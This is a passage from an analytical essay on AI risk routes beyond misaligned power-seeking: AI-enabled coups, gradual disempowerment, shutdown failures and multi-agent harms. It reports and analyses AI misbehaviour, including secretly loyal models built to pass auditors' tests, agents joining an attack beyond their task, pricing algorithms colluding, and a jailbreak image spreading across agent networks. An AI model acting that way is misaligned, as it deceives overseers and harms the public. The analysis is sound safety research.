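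On premise 2, Davidson sees few effective checks on the chief executives of the small number of companies that develop the most advanced AI. Filan asks why weapons manufacturers, which also make dangerous products, haven't staged coups. Davidson answers that they need soldiers to use the weapons, and that several competing manufacturers would have to conspire. A single dominant AI company with autonomous weapons would need neither soldiers nor the cooperation of competitors.

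Smaller crimes provide some evidence for premise 3. Many of the Hugging Face agents joined an attack that they knew was outside their task. A coup leader could also split the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the GTG-1002 hackers did, because much of it would resemble lobbying and security testing, which are legal. But none of this shows that an AI system would reliably follow one person through a long struggle for power.

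More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, which supports premise 4. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many of today's leaders would want to attempt one. A small elite might also gain control of the world's political and economic decisions without anyone attempting a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar contrasts deliberate power grabs with more gradual dynamics, which would not depend on premise 4.

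The record on premise 5 is mixed. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but elected leaders have removed checks on their power. Davidson thinks this has happened in Hungary. All of this evidence comes from a time when plotters needed human help, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when they don't.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He gives about the same figure for AI takeover. He explains the 10% by supposing that a coup requires two uncertain steps, each with a 40% probability, but that would give 16%. He then wonders whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or a president could stage the coup. His estimate, unlike Carlsmith's, has no deadline.

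The 10% figure covers roughly the first five premises, and only for one country. If half of such coups led to an existential catastrophe, the risk from them would be 5%, the same as Carlsmith's total in 2021. If only one in 20 did, it would be 0.5%. Whether this serious political danger is also an existential one therefore depends mostly on premise 6, for which Davidson gives no figure.

### When the AI keeps the power

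A coup leader could be mistaken about whom the AI serves. Suppose a president deploys an army of robots that he wrongly believes to be loyal. Davidson and colleagues accept that his coup might succeed until the robots seized power themselves. One could object that such coups are just another way for misaligned AI to gain power, which Carlsmith's argument already covers.

The power-seeking argument covers power grabs in which the AI is misaligned, but human power grabs and AI takeover would overlap completely only if misalignment were certain. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates put it well short of certain. If advanced AI agents are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them, he gives a 26% chance (40% × 65%) that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem worth deploying, and that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. In most of the remaining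 cases, a person with obedient AI could still take over.

Filan suggests that the danger of misalignment might at least deter people from plotting a power grab. A company that gave a model a secret loyalty would have shown that its models can hide their goals. The chief executive might then wonder whether the model was hiding another goal from him. Even a 5% chance of this would be a large risk for someone who already has a comfortable life.

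Davidson isn't convinced that fear of misalignment would stop a company's leaders from building a secretly loyal AI. The company could train the model to pass outside auditors' tests while keeping better tests of its own that the model had never seen. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can scheme well by themselves, because a million AI systems could work together on creating one. A company that sells its models widely has also already accepted some risk that they are misaligned. He concedes that a plotter would probably have to push the model into the military faster than rivals, which would add to that risk. Fear of misalignment is therefore a deterrent, but it works best on leaders who are already cautious.

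### The trade-off with alignment

If obedient AI makes coups possible, alignment research might make them more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes this as a dilemma about AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. Misaligned AI of this kind may disempower humanity, while the people who control an aligned one may use it to dominate everyone else.

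They argue that the second danger doesn't follow from the meaning of alignment alone. An AI system is aligned with the goals of some person or group, which they call the *alignment target*. The target could be one president, in which case nobody else's interests count, or it could be everyone whose interests matter morally.

Alignment comes in degrees. A system might share human goals closely enough not to take over, but not follow anyone reliably enough to carry out a coup. Alignment can also be *static*, where the system keeps its controller's original goals even if the controller's goals change, or *dynamic*, where the system's goals change with the controller's. A dynamically aligned system is more useful for a long plot in which the aims may shift.

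Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who rewarded different answers could use the same method to train a model to serve a dictator. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model provides the feedback instead of people. Its inventors acknowledged that this makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

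Most users can only write prompts, and some can retrain a model through the developer's service, but a company's own staff can also alter the model's internal workings. The people best placed to use alignment techniques for their own ends therefore work inside AI companies, where Davidson and colleagues see the greatest risk of secret loyalties.

Davidson replies, in part, that a president who wrongly believes his AI is aligned can still stage a coup, so a coup doesn't require solving alignment first. Davidson accepts that solving alignment would increase the risk of a coup if everyone would otherwise know it was unsolved, because a sensible president would not give an army to AI he knew he couldn't trust. Alignment matters more after the coup, because a misaligned AI eventually replaces the president, whereas he may stay in power if the AI is aligned.

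Suppose, for illustration, that leaders stage coups in 10 out of 100 possible futures, and misaligned AI takes over in 50, including five of those with coups. Then 50 futures end in AI rule and five in human dictatorship. If better alignment reduces AI takeovers to 10, including one in a future with a coup, nine futures end in dictatorship. Dictatorship becomes almost twice as common, but the number of futures that end in either AI rule or dictatorship falls from 55 to 19. Coups would have to happen in 50 futures, instead of 10, to cancel that gain.

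The result is much closer if AI takeover was unlikely to begin with. If better alignment reduced takeovers from five futures to one, a rise in coups from 10 futures to about 14 would cancel the gain. People who think AI takeover is likely therefore have less reason to worry about the trade-off than people who think it is unlikely.

Merging the leading AI projects into one involves a similar trade-off. It could reduce the pressure to race and make the models harder to steal, but it could also give a few people exclusive access to them. Davidson sees this as the main conflict between preventing coups and preventing AI takeover, since transparency, testing and whistleblower protection help with both. He would prefer several regulated projects, but he thinks a carefully designed single project could be safer than leaving AI companies with as few checks as they have now.

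### Rule by a person and rule by AI

A human dictatorship might be less permanent than AI rule, or less bad. Past dictators have died, lost the support of people around them or fallen to foreign armies. If the same happened to a ruler who took power with AI, humanity could recover, and the coup would not be an existential catastrophe.

A ruler could replace even his closest allies with reliably loyal AI, which would protect him from disloyal supporters. It could also pursue his goals after his death. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. This would require a different kind of obedience than a coup does. An AI system that does whatever its ruler currently wants would have no one to obey after his death, so he would have to fix its goals in advance, and those goals would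 have to survive every later upgrade.

Foreign governments would remain an obstacle unless the ruler's country could dominate them. The forum post suggests that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. Davidson thinks the United States would be unlikely to dominate other countries without a coup, because many powerful Americans support democracy and trade, and its AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. A dictator could overrule both groups, but rival powers would have strong reasons to resist. A coup in a small country would probably leave the rest of humanity in charge of its own future, even if it was terrible for the people who lived there.

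Even permanent rule over the whole world might be better under a human than under misaligned AI. Most people, including ruthless ones, value some of the things others do, such as friendship, and a ruler with almost unlimited resources could let everyone live comfortably while giving up little himself. He could also change his mind and give power back. But people who stage coups are unlikely to be especially kind, and a ruler who doesn't need anyone's cooperation has less reason to treat people well. Davidson says only that the choice between the president and the misaligned AI depends on "various philosophical considerations".

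A human dictatorship could be better than AI rule and still be an existential catastrophe, depending on how much of the future's value it would destroy. A ruler who kept billions of people comfortable but permanently prevented them from choosing a different way of life might destroy most of it. This is much harder to judge for a dictatorship than for AI systems with faulty objectives, so Carlsmith's 95% for his sixth premise can't be applied to the coup argument. The coup version of the premise deserves a considerably lower figure, because the dictatorship would also have to spread beyond one country and outlast its founder.

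## Gradual disempowerment through delegation

People could lose power without anyone deciding to take it from them, unlike when a ruler replaces soldiers with AI to seize power. In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. Every step can be legal and popular, and each AI system can do exactly what its owner asks.

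Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, defend the idea with six claims. In plain words:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
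3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it easier to lose influence over the rest.
6. If the systems drift far enough, humans will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

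### Explicit and implicit control

People exercise *explicit* control when they deliberately use votes and purchases to tell a government or a company what they want. They have *implicit* control when an institution has to take account of them because it needs them. A factory owner needs workers who are healthy enough to work and willing to turn up. A government needs taxpayers, as well as the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup.

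Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit control because no society has ever been without it. Implicit control also supports explicit control, since a government that ignores an election risks strikes and mutinies. Their co-author David Duvenaud goes further in an interview with Rob Wiblin, calling liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, democracy might not survive once states no longer need such citizens.

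Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many democracies treat them well because they vote, which suggests that explicit control gives people some protection even when they do little paid work. But their working children and grandchildren would also object if the government let pensioners starve.

In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. The two figures overlap because people spend much of what they earn. Companies therefore need ordinary people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and companies would have more reason to serve one another and less to make what people want.

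Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which humans have a smaller share of wealth and influence but may still live well, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

Suppose an economy triples in size while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 20%. Workers still earn as much in total as before. But if companies that run AI bid up the price of land and electricity, the same pay buys less food and housing, and workers become poorer in absolute terms. This calculation leaves out income from shares, savings and state benefits, which could make up the difference for people who receive them.

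### From one insurer to the state

Suppose an insurance company uses AI to decide claims and employs 1,000 people to review the decisions. The reviewers rarely find an error, so the company dismisses 900 of them. Each earned $60,000 a year, so the company saves $54 million and spends $4 million of that on extra computing. In the first year it keeps the other $50 million as profit. Then it cuts its prices, and rivals that still pay for full human review lose customers until they dismiss their reviewers too. A manager who believes in human review can keep it only as long as the company can afford to lose business.

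If each dismissed reviewer had paid $15,000 in tax, the government loses $13.5 million a year. A 25% tax on the company's extra profit brings back $12.5 million in the first year. Revenue falls by only $1 million, but the money now comes from one company instead of 900 people. As competition later lowers the insurers' profits, this revenue shrinks too, and the government looks for other companies to tax, such as those that sell AI.

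Kulveit and colleagues compare a government in this position to a *rentier state*, which is funded by something like oil revenue and needs little from its citizens. Such a government has less reason to educate people or give them a say. It may also automate its own offices and police, leaving fewer officials who could refuse an order.

Culture may change at the same time. A customer angry about an AI-written letter rejecting a claim may ask an AI companion what to do, and the companion may be better at calming the customer than at helping to organise a protest. AI also writes more of the news, entertainment and advertising that people see. Ideas used to spread only through people, which put some limit on how harmful to people a successful idea could be. Duvenaud worries that once AI systems exchange ideas with one another, culture could drift in ways that harm humans.

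These changes reinforce one another. Voters might ask for a law that requires human review, but by then the companies would have more money to lobby against it, the government would rely more on their taxes, and AI-written media would influence what voters think of it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could count on the state to fix problems in the economy, or on culture to fix problems in the state.

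The example depends heavily on whether the 900 reviewers find other work at similar pay. If they do, as many displaced workers have in the past, the tax base recovers and employers still need people. The argument succeeds only if AI is also cheaper than people at nearly all the new jobs, which has not been true of any earlier technology.

### Which premises the argument needs

Carlsmith's first two premises still apply, with changes. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people at most kinds of work and strong incentives to use it, but it doesn't require APS systems. A program that decides insurance claims well but has no model of what gaining power would achieve could still replace human reviewers.

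The gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on premises 3 and 4. Even if safe systems were easy to build, the insurer's rivals would have had the same reason to copy it, and no AI system in the example seeks power. Much of the doubt in Carlsmith's estimate therefore doesn't apply, but anyone making the argument has to explain how people would lose power, and fail to recover it, with no AI system working against them.

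Without premise 4, there may also be no trillion-dollar disaster to alarm people into responding. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there might be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose control, and that the loss might even feel like a relief. But a slow process gives people more time to respond, if they notice it.

As in premise 5, nearly all humans permanently lose their power, but here the cause is that institutions stop needing them. Like the grid ministry example, the insurance example falls outside Carlsmith's exception for people who knowingly share power with AI, because nobody chose the result.

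Premise 6 is harder to apply here. If people can't feed themselves, the outcome is clearly an existential catastrophe. Under relative disempowerment, they might live comfortably forever with little influence over the future. How bad this would be depends on what the automated institutions do and on how much human control matters for its own sake. As with coups, Carlsmith's 95% is not a good estimate in this case.

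The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a forerunner of this argument in his forum post *What failure looks like* (2019). In his first scenario, AI makes institutions much better at pursuing goals they can easily measure, such as fewer *reported* crimes, and worse at pursuing what people really want, such as safety. Humans slowly lose the ability to correct course. In his second scenario, AI systems seek influence and humans suddenly lose control, so it is much closer to Carlsmith's argument. Christiano attributes even the first scenario partly to the objectives that people give to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control even if each system faithfully carried out its designer's intentions.

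### Measuring a slow loss

If the loss has no dramatic moment, people need another way to notice it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. They model decisions in terms of *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

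For example, suppose a committee of five officials decides by majority. Any three of them can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. AI could reduce the officials' control in three ways:

- *Human disenfranchisement*: the ministry automates the work of two officials and abolishes their seats. Any two of the three who remain can now decide, which leaves only three minimal coalitions.
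- *AI enfranchisement*: AI agents take over two of the five seats. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, but only one is entirely human. If AI takes a third seat, the officials can no longer decide anything without an AI vote, and the three AI agents can decide everything without the officials.
- *Agenda control*: all five officials keep their seats, but an AI system chooses which three of 50 possible policies they get to consider.

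Agenda control is the hardest to detect. Anyone who looked only at the votes would see no change in the committee, and the officials might never learn about the other 47 policies.

The model also defines an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a group of AI systems or one human dictator, so an observer would have to check who belongs to it to tell the result of gradual disempowerment from that of a coup. The mathematics also can't show whether real institutions are moving towards this state.

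In real institutions, it may be hard to tell who has the power to decide. An official may have a formal veto but no time to read the case. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking it. An organisation could test whether its reviewers are still checking by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

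Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they can restore human decision-making. The ministry in the grid example would have failed this test years before the new minister asked people to take over.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines individual users instead of institutions. It uses automated, privacy-preserving analysis to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort people's view of reality, replace their judgements about what matters, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rate was higher for personal subjects such as relationships. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more favourably than others.

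Even at a rate below one in 1,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. But the study measures only the potential for harm, because a conversation usually doesn't reveal what the person did afterwards. It also covers only one company's users, and it can't show whether anyone lost influence over a government or an employer. Someone who lets Claude write a difficult message to a partner has delegated a personal decision but has not lost political power.

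The ratings are the most relevant result for gradual disempowerment because if people prefer a system that makes their decisions for them, competition will push developers to sell one, even if every user would be better off with a system that prompted them to think.

### When people can still switch AI off

People might seem safe as long as they can switch AI systems off. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, asks how disempowerment could become permanent even if researchers knew how to build powerful systems that shut down when asked. The post assumes that AI systems do roughly what the people in charge of them want and generally aren't misaligned power-seekers. It doesn't assume that every developer uses the safe method. GideonF describes eight paths:

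| Path | How people lose the switch, or can't use it | Does it require AI to seek power? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Only a company board or a dictator can order a shutdown | No |
| Voluntary handover | Owners give up the switch because they love the AI, think it deserves to govern, or fear that rivals will misuse the switch | No |
| Misaligned takeover | Someone builds unsafe systems, or the safe method fails on more powerful ones | Yes |
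| Legal lock-in | Laws give AI systems a right not to be shut down, or rights to vote and own property | No |
| Cultural drift | AI-made culture persuades people or AI systems that shutdown is wrong | No |
| Cost of shutdown | Human life depends on the systems, and nobody has a working backup | No |
| Uncompetitive veto | Organisations that use the switch lose to those that never do | No |
| Failed coordination | Each owner wants the others to shut down first | No |

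The first and third paths overlap with other routes. A dictator who controls all the switches has seized power in much the same way as a coup leader, and a takeover by misaligned AI may already fall under Carlsmith's argument.

Legal lock-in seems weaker on its own, since a legislature that grants AI systems rights can usually take them back. It would be harder to reverse if AI systems could vote, or if the constitution forbade any change to their rights.

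The last three paths reinforce one another. Suppose every country's hospitals and food supply run on AI. Shutting it down for a month would kill many people, and a country that did so alone would also fall behind its rivals. All the countries might prefer a joint shutdown, but each would do best if the others shut down and it didn't. GideonF doesn't consider the disempowerment permanent as long as people could still agree to a joint shutdown, however many years pass without an agreement.

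The post is an early summary written to get feedback, and it gives no probabilities. Four people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* mentored the project, so the post is better read as an extension of that paper's argument than as independent support.

### Advice, ownership and competition

Many critics expect the owners of aligned AI to notice that they are losing control and change course. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter says the scenario would be much less likely if developers who want to prevent AI systems from telling serious lies can do so, AI systems don't get strong property rights until people have good reason to trust them, and there is no world war that could destroy humanity.

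Under these conditions, shareholders still own the companies and receive their profits. If an AI-run company does something they hate, they can find out and stop it. The commenter therefore thinks the same pressures are more likely to concentrate power in a few humans, or to give it to AI that is misaligned in the ordinary way. The commenter asks for one simple story in which every step is plausible and *no* human ends up in control.

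The insurance example doesn't meet this requirement. It explains how employees and voters could lose influence, but some of the companies' shareholders may end up richer. To show that these shareholders would be disempowered too, the example would have to explain why they couldn't spend their money on what they wanted.

One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three conditions failing completely, and expected the condition about AI rights to fail first. The author also conceded that the paper contains too little about AI takeover, and was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it might make a takeover more likely. If it does, Carlsmith's argument would cover some of the risk, and delegation would help explain how misaligned systems gained so much power.

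Another reply relies on competition. Suppose company A tells its AI systems to make it as powerful as possible, and company B does the same but insists that humans stay in charge. If human control puts B at any disadvantage, A should gain on B. A critic answers that B's aligned systems could compete just as hard as A's and let humans decide later how to use the gains, so the disadvantage would be small and B would face it only once.

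B's share of resources depends heavily on whether human control takes some of its resources once or slows its growth every year. Suppose the companies start with equal resources. If human control takes a tenth of B's resources once and both companies then grow at the same rate, B keeps about 47% of the total. If control instead slows B's growth to 25% a year while the other company grows at 30%, B has only about 12% after 50 years, and its share keeps falling. The two sides rely mostly on intuition when they argue about which case is more realistic.

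Good advice also helps only those who want it. Another commenter notes that Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and all of them would have advised against the policy. A leader who ignores experts could ignore an AI adviser as well, or choose one that flatters him. A third commenter replies that people who refuse good advice would lose influence to people who take it. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold, but it wouldn't disappear.

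A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post about the paper, thinks gradual disempowerment is a problem but not by itself an existential one if some humans keep control. This is a serious challenge to the sixth claim. If 1,000 shareholders controlled the world through obedient AI, nearly everyone would be disempowered in Carlsmith's sense, but whether this was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the shareholders wanted, as it would with a human dictator.

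The distinction also affects probability estimates. One participant in the original discussion estimated a probability of about 40% for gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy taken together, and about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI. The 40% can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%, because it covers futures with and without human rulers, many of which might not be existential catastrophes.

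### Resistance and repair

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle difficult problems better and even increase people's effective control. Carlsmith's exception for knowingly sharing power could cover such a handover. But a deliberate handover that people have examined and could reverse is very different from one that happens because each company wants to save on wages.

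The same post suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. With an AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious, and powerful opponents would resist any correction. This is a good reason to treat takeovers and coups as more urgent. The argument is less reassuring about the later stages of delegation, when the people who knew how to do the work may have retired, as at the grid ministry.

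In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that many smaller harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. He says feedback only makes matters worse in both accounts. He expects some feedback to slow the process, because people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it.

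In the insurance example, a newspaper might expose a cruel decision by the AI. Customers might pay more for a company that promised human review, and the dismissed reviewers might campaign for a law. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

Expectations can also change the outcome. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people might react strongly to the prospect of very powerful AI whether or not it was close. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by people anticipating, interpreting and fighting over the possible arrival of such AI. In his view, the worst disruption might come before the technology people fear.

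He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say more about why resistance would fail than about how it might succeed. But they do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they argue that those who hold back lose out to competitors. A company that refuses to go through the door in Roland's metaphor may go bankrupt.

Jedlička doesn't establish that resistance would be strong enough either. Some of the social mechanisms he lists, such as emotional attachment to AI and dependence on earlier choices, could make delegation harder to reverse. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, and one that protects human work could lose ground to one that doesn't. His critique is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but the alternatives he describes include successful reform and violent conflict.

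### How much control people have now

David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's post, questions how much control people have to lose. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, they couldn't reliably make it happen, and certainly not quickly. Companies already ignore laws, and a few people already hold much of the power. Manheim thinks AI has had little to do with this so far.

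David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagrees about the last few years. He would also count older technologies that help turn money into influence, such as algorithmic trading and marketing. He leans towards seeing gradual disempowerment as continuing a historical trend, but says Duvenaud would put more stress on what changes once humans become redundant. By the end of the exchange, Manheim and Krueger roughly agreed.

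The difference in emphasis between Krueger and Duvenaud affects which remedies to try. If AI only continues an old trend, the remedies that have limited concentrated power before, such as competition law and trade unions, might work again. If redundancy changes the situation, some of them would stop working. A union can win higher pay by threatening to strike, but the threat means little to a company that no longer needs the union members' work.

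## Failures among many agents

As people hand more work to AI agents, those agents will increasingly deal with one another. Each agent acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation whose wishes it is supposed to carry out. In a *multi-agent failure*, the interaction of several agents causes harm, even if no single agent is faulty.

The power-seeking argument covers a failure among many agents if many misaligned systems collectively take power from nearly everyone. Carlsmith suggests climate change as a rough analogy, because each release of a risky system may add little to the danger and much of the harm falls on other people.

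The argument doesn't cover harm from agents that each do what their own principal wants, because their objectives aren't at fault.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to act together. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Neither copy would have seemed faulty if tested alone, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%). Models without this training failed in two (5%).

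In *conflict*, agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Each agent could gain by taking more, but the resource collapsed if the group took too much. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource going in only 54% of cases.

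*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms. A later study found that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. A 28% rise would take a margin of 10 cents a litre over the wholesale price to almost 13 cents. The owners got the profits they wanted at drivers' expense. Hammond and colleagues think the algorithms learned to collude. An algorithm could do this without any instruction, for example by learning that a price cut brings in few customers when the station across the road matches it within minutes.

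More capable models should miscoordinate less, because agents with the same goal can tell one another their plans. Conflict and collusion could get worse, since a more capable agent is better at serving its principal in ways that harm other people. The driving and GovSim figures come from models that are several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how often today's agents would fail. The petrol study is stronger evidence, because it measured real prices and the algorithms were much simpler than a language model.

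### Two faithful agents

The two national grids have agents that buy electricity from the same reserve plants. Each agent can be restrained and book only what its country needs, or be aggressive and book extra. The first number in each cell is the value to country A, and the second is the value to country B.

| | B is restrained | B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| A is restrained | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is aggressive | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

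If B is restrained, A's agent gets 5 for its country by being aggressive and 3 by being restrained. If B is aggressive, A's agent gets 1 by being aggressive and 0 by being restrained. Aggression is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two agents that faithfully serve their countries will therefore both be aggressive, and each country will get 1 when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and making either agent more loyal to its country wouldn't change the outcome.

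The result assumes that the agents meet once, choose independently and face no penalty. Restraint can pay if any of these assumptions is false:

- Suppose the agents may meet again, and each stays restrained until the other is aggressive, then is aggressive from then on. Breaking the pattern earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, against a steady 3. Restraint pays if the chance of another round is always at least 50%.
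- Suppose both agents run on the same model, so each expects the other to make the same choice with probability *p*. Restraint then has an expected value of 3*p* and aggression 5 − 4*p*, so restraint looks better once *p* is above about 71%. Some decision theorists think an agent should reason this way. Others object that A's choice doesn't cause B's.
- Suppose a regulator fines aggressive booking. Any fine above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other agent does.

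Carlsmith warns against moving too quickly from abstract games to "the concrete mess of social and political reality". He is writing about competition between AI developers, but the warning applies here too. Drug companies also compete to be first, without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. The grid agents would bid against each other every day, and their governments could sign a treaty, either of which might help avoid a bad outcome. The example proves that loyal agents aren't enough for a good outcome, but not how often the outcome will be bad.

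### Promises and threats

An agent that can bind itself to a course of action can escape the dilemma. Suppose A's agent commits to being restrained if, and only if, B's agent is. B now gets 3 if its agent is restrained and 1 if its agent is aggressive, so B's agent has a reason to be restrained. Software might be better than people at making such commitments, because one agent could in principle read another's code, though Hammond and colleagues note that this idea has no practical uses yet.

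The same ability makes threats more credible. In a version of the table with one entry changed, the shared network fails when both agents are aggressive, and each country gets −10. If A's agent visibly commits to aggression, B's agent does better by giving way and getting 0 than by fighting and getting −10. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, but if both commit before either sees what the other has done, both countries get −10. Some researchers call this a *commitment race*.

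A threat is also more credible if nobody can call it off, which gives principals a reason to remove human control. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Keeping a human in charge doesn't always help. In Iraq in 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but decided to trust it.

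### Harm that spreads

The behaviour of a network of agents also depends on how the agents are connected. In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is equivalent to losing about 6% of the remaining facts each time, which might seem tolerable in a single rewrite. Instructions could degrade in the same way as agents pass them on.

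Attacks can spread quickly from agent to agent. In 2024, researchers simulated networks of up to one million agents and found that a single doctored image could make one agent ignore its safety training and pass the attack on. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, the attack would reach a million agents in 20 steps. At step 15 it would have reached about 33,000 agents, or 3%, so a defender who thought the problem was still small would have only five steps left to stop it.

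Agents can also react to one another faster than people can intervene. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-speed trading algorithms made the crash worse but didn't cause it. For a few minutes, the losses were about as large as the damage in premise 4, although nothing suggests that any algorithm was seeking power against its owner's wishes. Prices soon recovered most of their losses, which is largely why people remember the episode as a scare rather than a disaster.

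### When a group acts like an agent

*Emergent agency* occurs when goals or abilities appear in a group although none of its members has them. A single termite can't build a mound and probably has no plan to build one, but a colony builds mounds very well. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that each aim to increase engagement or filter out unpopular posts. Together, the programs might steer users' political opinions as systematically as if that were their goal.

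Researchers writing about collective agency among advanced AI agents in early 2025 knew of no example and described the subject as speculative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came closer, since they divided up work and left tools for one another. But the goals of individual agents can explain most of what they did, so they are not a clear example.

The power-seeking argument could still cover a multi-agent failure if the group of agents behaved like a single agent. Carlsmith lists unexpected interactions among modular systems as one way that agent-like behaviour could arise without anyone designing it. If a group of agents sought power and together met his definition of an APS system, we could treat it as one system. It is harder to say whether the group would be misaligned, because that depends on what its designers intended, and nobody designs a group made up of agents from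 50 companies. One could instead ask whether any of the 50 companies wanted what the group was doing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, might first appear as a group of narrower agents with complementary skills. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take this possibility seriously and call it the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*. If it is right, a developer who tests every agent separately could miss the most capable system in existence.

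*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that agents trade with one another in virtual "sandbox" economies with market rules, audits, reputations and human oversight. It classifies them by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. A sealed economy would keep a crash among agents from spreading to the human economy. But the grid agents couldn't buy real electricity in a sealed economy, so a useful one has to let some effects through, including some harmful ones.

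### Who answers for a chain of agents

Suppose a shop owner asks her AI assistant to cut shipping costs. The assistant hires a freight agent, which hires a customs agent, and the customs agent files a false declaration. The owner has never heard of the customs agent and couldn't realistically have checked its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), another Google DeepMind paper, warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains like this one.

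The paper suggests *liability firebreaks*, points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. If the freight agent accepted liability, the company behind it would have to pay for the false declaration. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom would let investigators follow the chain. Firebreaks would work badly if the company had no money, or if agents stopped so often that owners began approving every request without reading it.

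*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes tying each agent to an accountable human owner and giving it only limited, temporary permissions. In its example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The proposal would limit the damage one agent could do and make it easier to find the person responsible.

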